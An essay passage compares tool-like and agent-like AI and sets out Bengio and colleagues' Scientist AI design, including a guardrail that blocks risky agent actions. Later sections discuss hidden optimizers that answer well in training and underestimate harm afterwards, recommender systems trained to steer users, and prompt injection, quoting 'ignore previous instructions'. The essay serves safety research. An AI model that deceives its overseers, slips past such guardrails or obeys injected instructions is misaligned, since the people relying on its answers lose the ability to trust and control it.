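The last column matters most to the argument. Dropping the check saves a sixth of the time with the original machine. With a machine 100 times as fast, the person accounts for 95% of the time, so dropping the check makes the process 21 times as fast. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, even a perfect program can at most double the firm's speed. He thinks this helps explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. No firm could stay profitable with many people in such a loop,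 so when something went wrong, it was hard for anyone to find the fault before the losses mounted.

The arithmetic is correct, but it includes only time. Suppose a check costs 10 in wages and delay, and an uncaught mistake costs 1,000. If the checker catches a mistake in 2% of cases, the check saves 20 on average and is worth keeping. If the machine improves until the checker catches a mistake in only 0.5% of cases, the check saves 5 and is no longer worth it. But if people then trust the machine with decisions where a mistake costs 10,000, the same check saves 50, so it is worth keeping again. Several people can also check different results at once, or one person can check a sample, although sampling will miss some mistakes.

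In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted the argument for fast decisions but rejected it for slow ones. He expected competition to push people into handing over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading shares. In strategic decisions, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can decide well can also suggest good options for a person to choose from. For example, American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response.

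Much of the work that people now give to agents falls between these cases. A coding agent may take hundreds of small steps in an afternoon. None is strategic, but requiring a person to approve each one would slow the agent down enormously. If the person approves only the plan and the finished program, the agent keeps most of its speed, but nobody watches what it does in between.

Branwen argues that human involvement causes mistakes as well as delays. In "advanced chess", a person plays with a program's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, in Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also expects people to get worse at checking the program as they lose skills they no longer practise, as drivers do when they follow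 satellite navigation. Chess players could notice when the human had become a liability because every game has a result within hours, but a doctor or an official may wait years to learn whether overruling the machine was right.

### Users want the result

Branwen also argues that advice is only a substitute for what people want. A traveller would rather be taken to the destination than be given good directions for driving there. An investor wants the profit and has little use for a tip that is valid for a few microseconds.

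In the previous section's example, a fruit grower who heeded only half of the frost warnings paid 22 a night on average. A machine that received the same forecast and covered the trees after every warning would reduce the cost to 14. The saving of 8 a night comes entirely from acting on every warning.

But the machine must act on the right values. Suppose covering the trees costs a second grower 70 a night. This grower does best by never covering them and losing an average of 30 a night to frost. A machine with the first grower's settings would cover the trees on 40% of nights, raising the average cost to 0.4 × 70 + 6 = 34. An advisory system with the same wrong settings would not harm a grower who ignored it. Users gain from letting a system act for them when they can easily say what they want, as with a taxi ride. Someone choosing between medical treatments may need to see the options before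 knowing what they want. Drexler makes a similar point, and wants advisers to offer options with different mixtures of costs, benefits and risks.

Another example in Branwen's essay suggests that companies, and not only users, may want agents. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a person would watch next with one trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that takes account of the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, by the company's measure, and that the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. Viewers still chose from a list of suggestions, so the system remained advisory in form, but its training rewarded it for changing what they did. Branwen suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has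 become a "secret agent" in the same way, because Google keeps adjusting it to increase its use.

Branwen allows that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain, partly because developers and their customers compete. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who defends the separation of intelligence from agency, concedes much of this. He does not claim that people could get the same economic benefits from tools alone, and he accepts that some AI systems will drive cars, write code and execute trades.

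### An agent can choose only to answer

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer questions. When acting would not help, it answers and does as well as the tool, and when acting would help, it does better. Let *T* be the set of ways in which a tool can behave, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V(π)* the value to the user of behaviour *π*. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

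max over *π* in *A* of *V(π)* ≥ max over *π* in *T* of *V(π)*.

As with free forecasts, though, the extra freedom is harmless only to a system that uses it well.

Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of acting to outweigh the losses from exploring. These assumptions matter because the inequality compares the best possible behaviours, while training produces behaviour that is good but not optimal. Suppose acting is worth 5 more than answering in half of all cases and 40 less in the other half. An agent that always tells these cases apart gains an average of 2.5 per case over a tool. If it wrongly acts in a fraction *e* of the harmful cases, it loses 20*e* per case on average, so it beats the tool only if *e* is below 12.5%. If acting in a harmful case is worth 1,000 less than answering, instead of 40 less, *e* must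 be below 0.5%. Developers usually have the least data about rare and very harmful cases.

The proof also assumes that *V* measures what the user wants. If developers train an agent on a rough substitute, such as the time people spend watching videos, the agent can use its extra freedom to increase that measure in ways that harm the user. The freedom to act also creates a burden even when the agent never uses it, because an owner who gives a system access to a bank account has to protect that access against theft, mistakes and hostile instructions. The inequality therefore holds for an ideal agent, and people who prefer tools mostly doubt that anyone can build one.

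### Acting as a way of learning

The essay's boldest claim is that tools will be worse even at answering questions, because a system that cannot act learns less. Part of the support comes from active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it learns from.

Suppose engineers want to find the temperature above which a new battery fails, and know only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test shows whether one battery survives at one temperature, so the failure point lies between the highest temperature a battery has survived and the lowest at which one has failed. If the engineers test at random temperatures, this range is about 2,000/*n* degrees wide on average after *n* tests, so narrowing it to one degree takes about 2,000 tests. If they always test at the middle of the range, each test halves it, and ten tests are enough, because 1,000/2¹⁰ is slightly less than 1.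 To reach a tenth of a degree, the random method needs about 18,000 more tests and the halving method needs four more.

For this kind of problem, according to *Activized Learning* (2011), a learner that halves the range with each label needs log₂(*m*) + 1 labelled examples to match a passive learner that has *m*. For example, it needs 11 to match a passive learner that has 1,024. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) also describes the improvement as exponential.

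The gain depends on clear answers, but batteries vary, and near the critical temperature some will survive and others will fail. To tell whether 51% or 49% of batteries survive at a given temperature, the engineers need on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, tests, however cleverly they choose the temperatures. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, because of such cases, active learning with noisy answers cannot achieve an exponential speed-up in general. A learner can achieve it if it may abstain when the possible answers are almost equally likely.

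Branwen counts many other kinds of choice as agency. A neural network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and some networks use more computation on harder questions. Training software can pick the most informative examples or adjust its own settings. These techniques improve predictions, and attention is now standard in language models. But they work inside the computation or training process and give the system no power over anything else. A text predictor with attention is still a predictor, so these examples don't show that a developer who wants good predictions must build an agent.

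Other examples do involve acting on an environment. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games. A program that has seen only human games may also respond badly to moves so poor that people never play them. A robot learning to grip objects faces a similar difficulty. A record of random arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so the robot has to make its best attempt, learn from the result and try again.

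AlphaGo practised in a simulated game, though, where losing did no harm. The finished program could also have displayed its best move and left a person to play it. Developers can therefore let a system act during training and still restrict it to advice afterwards. Drexler also describes systems that act without learning as they do so. Developers can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better version centrally and send it out, while no individual car learns on the road.

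Branwen admits that these methods are harder to build, usually need more computation and sometimes need more data, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Barak points out that developers can adjust a model trillions of times on stored text, but not if each adjustment has to wait for an action and its reward. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That figure is out of date because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, but they still start with prediction. Researchers can use experiments with language models to test whether acting also improves forecasts.

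### Search and experiment outside the predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that a competitive AI has to search, experiment and adapt. They agree that the whole system may need to do these things, but argue that the learned predictor only needs to estimate probabilities. Decisions about what to look up or test can be made by people or by ordinary scaffold code, which people can read and audit.

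In the battery example, the code would query the predictor for the probability of failure at each temperature. It would then request a test at the temperature where that probability is closest to one half, include the result in the next query, and repeat. This keeps nearly all the advantage of running 10 tests instead of 2,000, and the aim of narrowing the range is written in a line of code instead of hidden in the weights of a neural network.

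Bengio and colleagues set conditions on using such tools. A call to outside software must reduce the error on the current question, and the predictor may use the result only as information. The system first records a new document as a claim by its author, so that the predictor doesn't treat it as fact. If part of the system learns which calls to make, developers must define its success as better prediction and never as an effect on the world.

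These conditions exclude some of the learning that Branwen has in mind. AlphaGo's self-play, for example, rewarded moves for leading to victory. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor through interaction and feedback on its effects falls outside their analysis and brings back the pressure towards goals that they want to avoid. A scaffold could still control a robot's attempts, and developers could train a later predictor on the records, but this is likely to be slower than learning from each attempt. How much this would reduce performance is an open question.

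A predictor combined with a scaffold that carries out its answers may also be an agent, even though the predictor alone isn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the Scientist AI design, warns of this much as Tallinn warned Karnofsky in 2011, and adds that a user could build such an agent inadvertently. The reply to Branwen thus accepts that people will want systems that search and act, and proposes keeping the goals where people can inspect them.

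### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent contains a predictor, although the argument so far has treated the two as rivals. The agent in the proof receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. One example in the paper is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. For the robot to choose well, its behaviour must reflect how likely each plan is to fail.

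The theorem uses two numbers to describe how capable the agent is. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals that it can handle in sequence. The failure rate *δ* limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so that it succeeds at least (1 − *δ*) times as often. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

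√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof relies on the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on an unknown share of pushes. An experimenter tells a robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A robot that always chooses the likelier success presses the right button for low values of *k* and the left button for high ones. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the robot switches between *k* = 29 and *k* = 30, and the experimenter can infer the 30% from that switch without looking inside the robot.

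If *P* is one half, *n* is 201 and the agent is as good as possible, the formula gives an error of at most 0.05. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to 0.1. An agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals must therefore encode accurate predictions, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that considers only the immediate results of its next action need not encode such predictions.

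The experimenters tested the method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. Its version of the theorem also needs the agent to handle fewer goals, although for agents that choose at random it requires a failure rate below one half.

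These results mean that developers can't build a general agent that lacks the knowledge needed for prediction. That fits Branwen's picture of an agent as a tool with something added, and Karnofsky's view that the predicting function is the hard part. The theorem doesn't show that a good predictor must turn into an agent or, as Richens and colleagues point out, that an agent uses its model to plan. They suggest that people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than the real world.

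### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2023 that skill at long tasks goes together with wanting things. By "wanting" he meant only a pattern of behaviour in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, as a chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises, so a system that completes them must repeatedly find its way back to the target. Soares therefore thought that the models of the time showed few signs of wanting things for much the same reason that they were poor at long tasks.

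Soares acknowledged that the claim is close to a tautology when "wanting" is defined this way. The choice of design depends on where the steering takes place. Bridge builders also return to their target after every setback, and they steer through schedules, contracts and meetings that others can inspect. Bengio and colleagues would put the steering into code so that others can inspect it too.

Soares also claimed, with less argument, that the target a system learns to pursue may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and admiration, and they invented contraception. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not support this claim, because their agents pursue whichever goal someone gives them.

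An earlier example of Soares's has held up less well. In 2017 he described how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without, for example, flooding the room. A participant in the forum thread *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* replied that a robot built on a model like GPT-4 would probably fill the cauldron and stop, since such models already interpreted most requests with common sense. Another participant objected that this would not help if someone trained a system to pursue a simple goal relentlessly. Models have since become much better at long tasks. If Soares is right, they should also have become harder to divert from a target.

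### General ability from bounded services

Drexler questions whether general ability has to belong to a single agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a bounded task, together with services that develop new ones. If a customer needs something that no existing service provides, the development services build one that does, so the collection can extend to any task even though none of its parts pursues open-ended goals.

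His simplest example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing psychology, history and engineering, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and making plans for the future would not improve the result. For engineering design, he imagines one component that turns a conversation into a specification and others that generate, simulate and score candidate designs. People say what they want and choose among the results. Human oversight adds value because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

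Drexler concludes that a single self-modifying agent would offer no compelling advantage. But his services include stable agents with bounded tasks, so his position is broader than the strict form of Karnofsky's tool AI. He can accept that a system that drives a car is worth more than one that gives directions, and still deny that anyone needs an agent with goals of unlimited scope. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it.

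Drexler also suggests that developers could train advisers not to manipulate their clients by rewarding advice for the results it would have if followed, rather than the results it actually has. Making a client more likely to accept the advice would then earn the adviser no extra reward. Developers would still need some way to judge what would have happened if a client had followed rejected advice, which is the difficulty that Othman and Sandholm's example exposed. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for users, users may choose advice because it is appealing rather than because it is good.

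The industry has only partly followed his picture. Companies sell AI services for particular jobs, but one general model often performs many of them, including translation and programming. The limits on each service then come mainly from the scaffold and the permissions, which an operator can change, and less from what the model can do.

### How Karnofsky's expectation has fared

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Eleven years later, participants in the forum thread about the cauldron assessed this claim. One credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

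That verdict was early. In 2023 most such agents were experimental scaffolds around chatbots, and a defender of Karnofsky could have replied that the products people relied on were still tools. That reply no longer works in 2026, because leading developers reward their models for completing tasks, build the scaffolds themselves and sell agents that write and run software with little supervision. Strictly, Karnofsky's prediction can't be judged yet, because people still disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI. But it was wrong about what companies would build once they had generally capable models, and Branwen was right.

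Karnofsky was more accurate about where general ability would come from. Models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting text, before developers rewarded them for completing tasks, and the first general system that most people used was a chatbot that answered questions. Branwen's essay suggested that systems confined to prediction would fall behind in intelligence, but he later added that he had been struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Prediction produced more ability than his argument implied, though the resulting systems were less distinct from agents than Karnofsky had hoped, since a scaffold can easily turn a predictor into an agent.

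Karnofsky also claimed that a general AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent. The market success of agents is not evidence against this claim, because buyers can prefer the riskier system for its speed and convenience.

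## The formal case for a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montréal the same year, is trying to build it. Its researchers hold that a system's agency depends on how much it can do, how strongly it pursues goals and how intelligent it is, and they plan to increase only its intelligence.

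The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories fit the data equally well but imply different answers, the inference machine should give a probability that reflects both.

Bengio and his co-authors foresaw three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments. AI researchers could use it to work out how to build more intelligent systems safely, which Bengio and his co-authors think is especially dangerous to attempt with agents. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 conference talk, Bengio suggested that such a guardrail could also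 reject dangerous inputs before they reach the agent.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the 2025 proposal in mathematical form and argued that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To see how the parts of their design fit together, suppose a doctor asks whether a new heart drug lowers mortality. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

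People write to persuade, flatter and deceive as well as to inform. A model that learns to reproduce their writing may also reproduce the motives behind it. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a program to rewrite every source before training, a step they call epistemic contextualization.

The program would record direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It would record nearly everything else as a communication act, with a note of who said it, where and when. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. The same method works for moral claims, because philosophers can agree that somebody said "torture is wrong" even if they disagree about whether it can be true at all. If the rewriting works, every record is true, including records of false claims.

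In the doctor's case, the manufacturer has announced that its drug saves lives. The program stores this as "The manufacturer stated in March 2026 that the drug lowers mortality". It stores the conclusions of a journal article in the same way, with the authors, journal and date. The trial's data on which patients died can be stored as facts.

The statement "the drug lowers mortality" appears in the data only as a claim that people make. Bengio and colleagues treat its truth as a latent variable, something nobody has observed directly and the predictor must estimate. To explain a record of someone's claim, the predictor has to consider whether the claim is true. Facts about the world can explain why many unconnected people say the same thing and why their measurements agree, so a predictor that estimates those facts well should also explain the records better.

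The doctor can then ask whether the drug lowers mortality or, as a separate query, whether most cardiologists would say that it does. The two answers may differ.

But wording facts and claims differently doesn't guarantee that the predictor treats them differently. Training might produce a network that treats "the drug lowers mortality" as if it meant "experts would accept that the drug lowers mortality". The two statements agree on most of the data and differ only where experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning, because the meaning it learns has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions all at once. They call this an assumption and suggest testing it with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

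### Estimating the probability

The predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting estimate, or prior, with the evidence. If *D* is the rewritten data, *x* is the context of the query and *y* is the statement in question, the target is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Suppose the prior probability that the drug works is 0.3. The manufacturer would praise the drug with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.6 if it does not. The trial results are four times as likely if the drug works. The posterior is then

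(0.3 × 0.9 × 4) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 1) = 0.72.

The manufacturer's statement alone would have raised the probability only from 0.3 to 0.39. A hundred news articles that copy the statement would hardly change the result, because journalists would probably have copied it whether or not the drug works. A model that imitates text might instead repeat the claim because it is common.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of theories it can consider, not on the effects those answers will have. An honest answer can still be wrong. Given misleading trial results, an honest predictor might assign a probability of 0.72 to the claim that a drug works when the drug does nothing.

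Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all possible theories of the world. Developers would therefore train a neural network to reduce a loss, which is zero only when all the network's answers match the posterior. The network may give a quick answer to the doctor's query, such as 0.85. The system gets a slower and better answer by using the Explainer, another trained model that proposes hidden causes and other statements that may bear on the query.

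Here the Explainer might propose "The doctors gave the drug to healthier patients". The predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.2. It gives the drug a 0.4 chance of lowering mortality if the statement is true and 0.8 if it is false. The average is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Real queries would have far too many possible statements to consider, so the system would average over a small sample. It can show the doctor these statements with the final number, so the doctor can check how the trial assigned its patients. The Explainer does not determine which statements are true, but if it never generates the statement that the patients who got the drug were healthier, the average may miss that possibility.

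In this example, training could correct the network without waiting for anything to happen in the world, because the quick answer of 0.85 contradicts the other three probabilities and the loss penalises such contradictions. Wrong numbers can also agree with each other, so the loss must tie the numbers to the data as well. Bengio and colleagues state what a suitable loss must achieve, but they do not give a complete one.

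### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select predictors for the effects of their deployed answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired. This applies to good effects too, so developers must not prefer one version of the predictor because it leads doctors to save more patients. They also must not prefer a version because its users like it.

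The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences. A hospital might ask how many patients would die if it adopted the drug, and training may penalise an answer that differs from the posterior. If the hospital then adopts the drug, its later records can become training data for a new predictor as ordinary observations, but they cannot influence the current training run.

This rule removes the reward for causing predictable events, such as the bank run in the newspaper example. It is easier to enforce inside a training program than in a market. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a predictor by how well each version did after deployment. But even if every company follows the rule, customers who keep buying from the company whose predictor they find most persuasive are selecting for persuasiveness, which no training run rewarded.

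Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, through symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it changes the predictor in the same way when possible futures that are equally likely under the prior are exchanged and the past is left unchanged. The definition requires this symmetry of the training, not of every predictor along the way, because most partly trained predictors will make asymmetric errors.

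Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step to the left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and a predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting a high chance of a step to the right when the number is below 10 and a low chance when it is above. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot do this, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much protection the rule gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which they do not analyse. They also acknowledge that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

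### Releasing or withholding an answer

The scaffold receives the predictor's 0.72 and decides whether the doctor should see it. It first queries the predictor about a harmful event *H*, which people define in ordinary language. Here *H* might be "many patients die because they stop taking a treatment that works". The guardrail compares the probability of *H* if the scaffold releases the answer with its probability if the scaffold withholds it:

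increase in risk = logit(*P*(*H* | released)) − logit(*P*(*H* | withheld)),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A negative result counts as zero. If the increase reaches a limit α, the scaffold outputs "no prediction".

Suppose α is 0.5 and *H* has a probability of 0.1% if the scaffold withholds the answer. In a hospital, releasing the answer might raise this to 0.12%. The natural log of the probability rises by about 0.18, which is less than α, so the doctor sees the answer. On a public website, some readers might stop taking their current medicine, and the probability might rise to 0.5%. The log rises by about 1.61, so the scaffold withholds the same answer.

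The guardrail rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. If the drug works and hospitals are waiting for the answer, patients may die if it is withheld, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. Many small risks can also add up. If fifty answers each raised the logit of harm by 0.1 and the increases added together, the odds of harm would be about 148 times as high, even though every answer had passed the check. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. They have to assume that even the ideal posterior, used with this guardrail, would stay within that limit.

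The scaffold also deals with performative predictions. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors suggested asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence, an idea close to the counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if the scaffold published a particular answer, and the scaffold searches for an answer that would remain accurate after publication. If there is none, it can publish one that comes close. In the bank run example, both 0.3 and 0.95 would remain accurate, and the scaffold may choose 0.3 because it does less harm. The preference for avoiding a bank run is then a rule in code that people can read and audit.

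### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor that underestimates harm in the right places could let a whole series of harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the logit of *H* by more than A_safe, compared with never answering anything. They judge this increase by the ideal posterior and not by the predictor's own estimate. Their main theorem is

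probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose all the predictors that could exist at the start of training are sorted into narrow bands by loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

The following numbers are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Increase |
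|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 5× |
| Middle | 3 in a million | 60 in a million | 20× |
| Low | 2 in a million | 100 in a million | 50× |

R_shell is 3 in a million and C_bad is 50, so the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 150 in a million, or 0.015%. The true chance is no more than 100 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the largest fraction, from the middle band, with the largest increase, from the low band. If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 3, which would rule nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

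The proof takes only a few lines because the overall chance is an average over the bands. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once C_bad exists. The case for safety therefore depends on whether both factors are small, and nobody can yet calculate either directly.

R_shell is expected to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. One example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

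The theorem does not assume independence, but the example does, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A network that treats agreeing with a user as harmless could make all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in the band had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad error of this kind increases the loss, especially since they require training to include enough questions about safety. The flawed predictor would then be in a higher-loss band. But R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, so it could still be large. A more detailed version of the theorem treats each band separately and handles this case better, as long as training rarely ends in the high-loss bands.

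In that version, the dangerous fraction of a band after training is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − *d*Ψ).

Here *d* is roughly the number of queries the predictor could answer, Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rare as *d* grows, and N is the number of patterns of error that would cause the harm. K_μ and K measure how much the starting point and the training favour those patterns. With invented values of 1,000 for *d*Ψ and 100 for the other terms together, the fraction is at most e^−900. According to the paper, however, harmful errors might barely affect the loss. In that case *d*Ψ could be far smaller, and with a value of 50 the formula would give no protection.

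They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if a property it responds to were more common among them. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the quantities that guide training also predict which networks are dangerous.

Researchers could also search the bands for dangerous predictors. This could refute the claim that R_shell is small if they found many, but it could not prove the claim. The low-loss bands are particularly hard to search. Researchers can't sample them just by creating many networks with random starting weights, because such networks almost never predict well. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions.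 The main open question is whether real training would meet those conditions.

A simpler result doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor eventually will be too. But developers always have to stop training after a finite amount of computation, and this result doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be safe by then.

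### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Training that rewards only accurate prediction might still produce a network containing a process that pursues a goal. Such a hidden optimizer could answer well during training and underestimate harm later. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies regardless of how the optimizer arose. To cause serious harm, it would have to make the same rare pattern of coordinated errors as any other dangerous predictor, and training would not reward those errors.

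This reply is weaker if goal-directed processes are also good at prediction. A process that plans how to solve a hard problem might give better answers, and training could favour it for that reason alone. The paper would count any resulting link with danger as accidental, but C_bad would still be large. The paper adds that the predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes a plan spread over many queries harder to carry out.

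A related difficulty is that a network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". In the drug example, the network might contain signs of fraud in the trial data without the Explainer proposing fraud. The design helps somewhat, because the system uses the same language for observed facts and hidden causes, so a user can ask directly whether the data are fraudulent. The stated reasons also help determine the final probability, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion.

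Bengio and colleagues concede that these measures only partly solve the problem, because a network may contain information that no sentence captures. They argue that the safety bound does not need a full solution, since hidden information becomes dangerous only through coordinated errors. The bound therefore depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad.

### Limited computation and competition

The accuracy argument describes what happens as data and computation grow without limit. A real predictor's estimates will differ from the posterior by an unknown amount. The paper leaves measuring this error to future work and recommends safety margins in the meantime. If the estimates are within 0.05 of the posterior and a hospital accepts risks below 0.2, the hospital should act only on estimates below 0.15.

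The guarantee of accuracy also applies to queries in general, not to each one. A predictor could be overconfident about a few rare queries and still count as accurate. This matters because dangerous situations tend to be unusual, and an agent behind the guardrail might seek them out.

Bengio and colleagues answer part of the worry about competition by letting a scaffold search and run experiments for the predictor. Cost is a separate problem, because developers could not build on the language models they already have, which have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues claim that the rewritten data lose no information and that a good enough predictor could in principle also predict the next word of a text, as language models do, with similar computing power. They have not tested this claim.

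TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying in 2025 that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. If so, a company that already has a capable agent would have to pay for a second system of similar capability to get any safety benefit from a guardrail.

### Criticism from outside

Critics outside LawZero doubt that a system can learn cause and effect without acting. Hospital records alone may not show whether a drug kept patients alive or a hidden factor made them more likely both to take it and to survive. A randomised trial would show which, but the predictor cannot run one.

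The predictor can still learn from trials that other people have run, from the order of events, and from what people have written about causes. If nobody has done the right experiment, the scaffold can recommend one. The criticism is therefore strongest in new fields, where an agent that runs its own experiments may learn much faster.

Another criticism, long made of tool AI, is that the best answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might be a plan to build a powerful agent. In the 2026 design, the predictor only estimates whether statements about plans are true, so a person or another system has to propose the plans. LawZero describes the complete Scientist AI as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. The theorem covers the estimator, but the safety of the whole system also depends on the generator, the scaffold and the people who follow the plan.

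### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that rewrites sources, but they have not finished an algorithm for it. The program would have to decide, for example, whether a file of trial results contains measurements or someone's report of them. If the program accepted a fraudulent file as fact, the predictor would base its predictions on a falsehood.

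The bound does not cover ordinary mistakes. Suppose the drug has a fatal side effect that appears after ten years, but the trial lasted two. An honest predictor could miss it, and so could the ideal posterior used to measure danger. The bound also does not protect against people who misuse accurate answers, or who choose the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

An agent built on the predictor needs its own safety case, and so does a deployment in which several predictors interact. Bengio and colleagues think their design should resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a system will read. They expect this because the program would record "ignore previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote. They leave testing this idea to future work.

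People also have to choose the harmful event *H*. The authors regard this as a very difficult moral question, and they accept that writing a definition that holds up against a system trying to exploit it might amount to solving AI alignment. They believe an imperfect definition is good enough here because only the guardrail uses it, and nothing in the predictor's training rewards exploiting its flaws.

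### What LawZero has built so far

As of late November 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Scientist AI or any test of one. Its published case consists mainly of the design and the formal argument.

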